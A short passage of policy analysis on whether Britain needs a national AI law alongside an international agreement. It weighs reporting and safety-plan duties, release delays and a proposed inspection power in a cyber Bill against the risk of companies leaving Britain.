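British rules can deal with products that people use in Britain, as the Grok case showed. They can do little about an AI system in California improving its successor, which was the subject of the institute's letter, and Kendall is right that this requires an international agreement. But the need for an agreement is a weaker reason to have no national law, since Britain could have both, and the law may help bring about the agreement.

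How much weight Reynolds's warning carries also depends on what the law requires. If ministers could delay a model's release, companies would have a strong reason to avoid Britain. A duty to report incidents and publish safety plans would add little to what EU and Californian law already requires of the same companies, so few would be likely to leave over it. Such a duty would also turn part of what Burnham and Kendall asked for on 30 November into a legal obligation. The government's own clause in the cyber Bill falls between these two options. Ministers have not explained why a broad power to inspect foreign AI companies would put access to their models at less risk than a duty to test those models.
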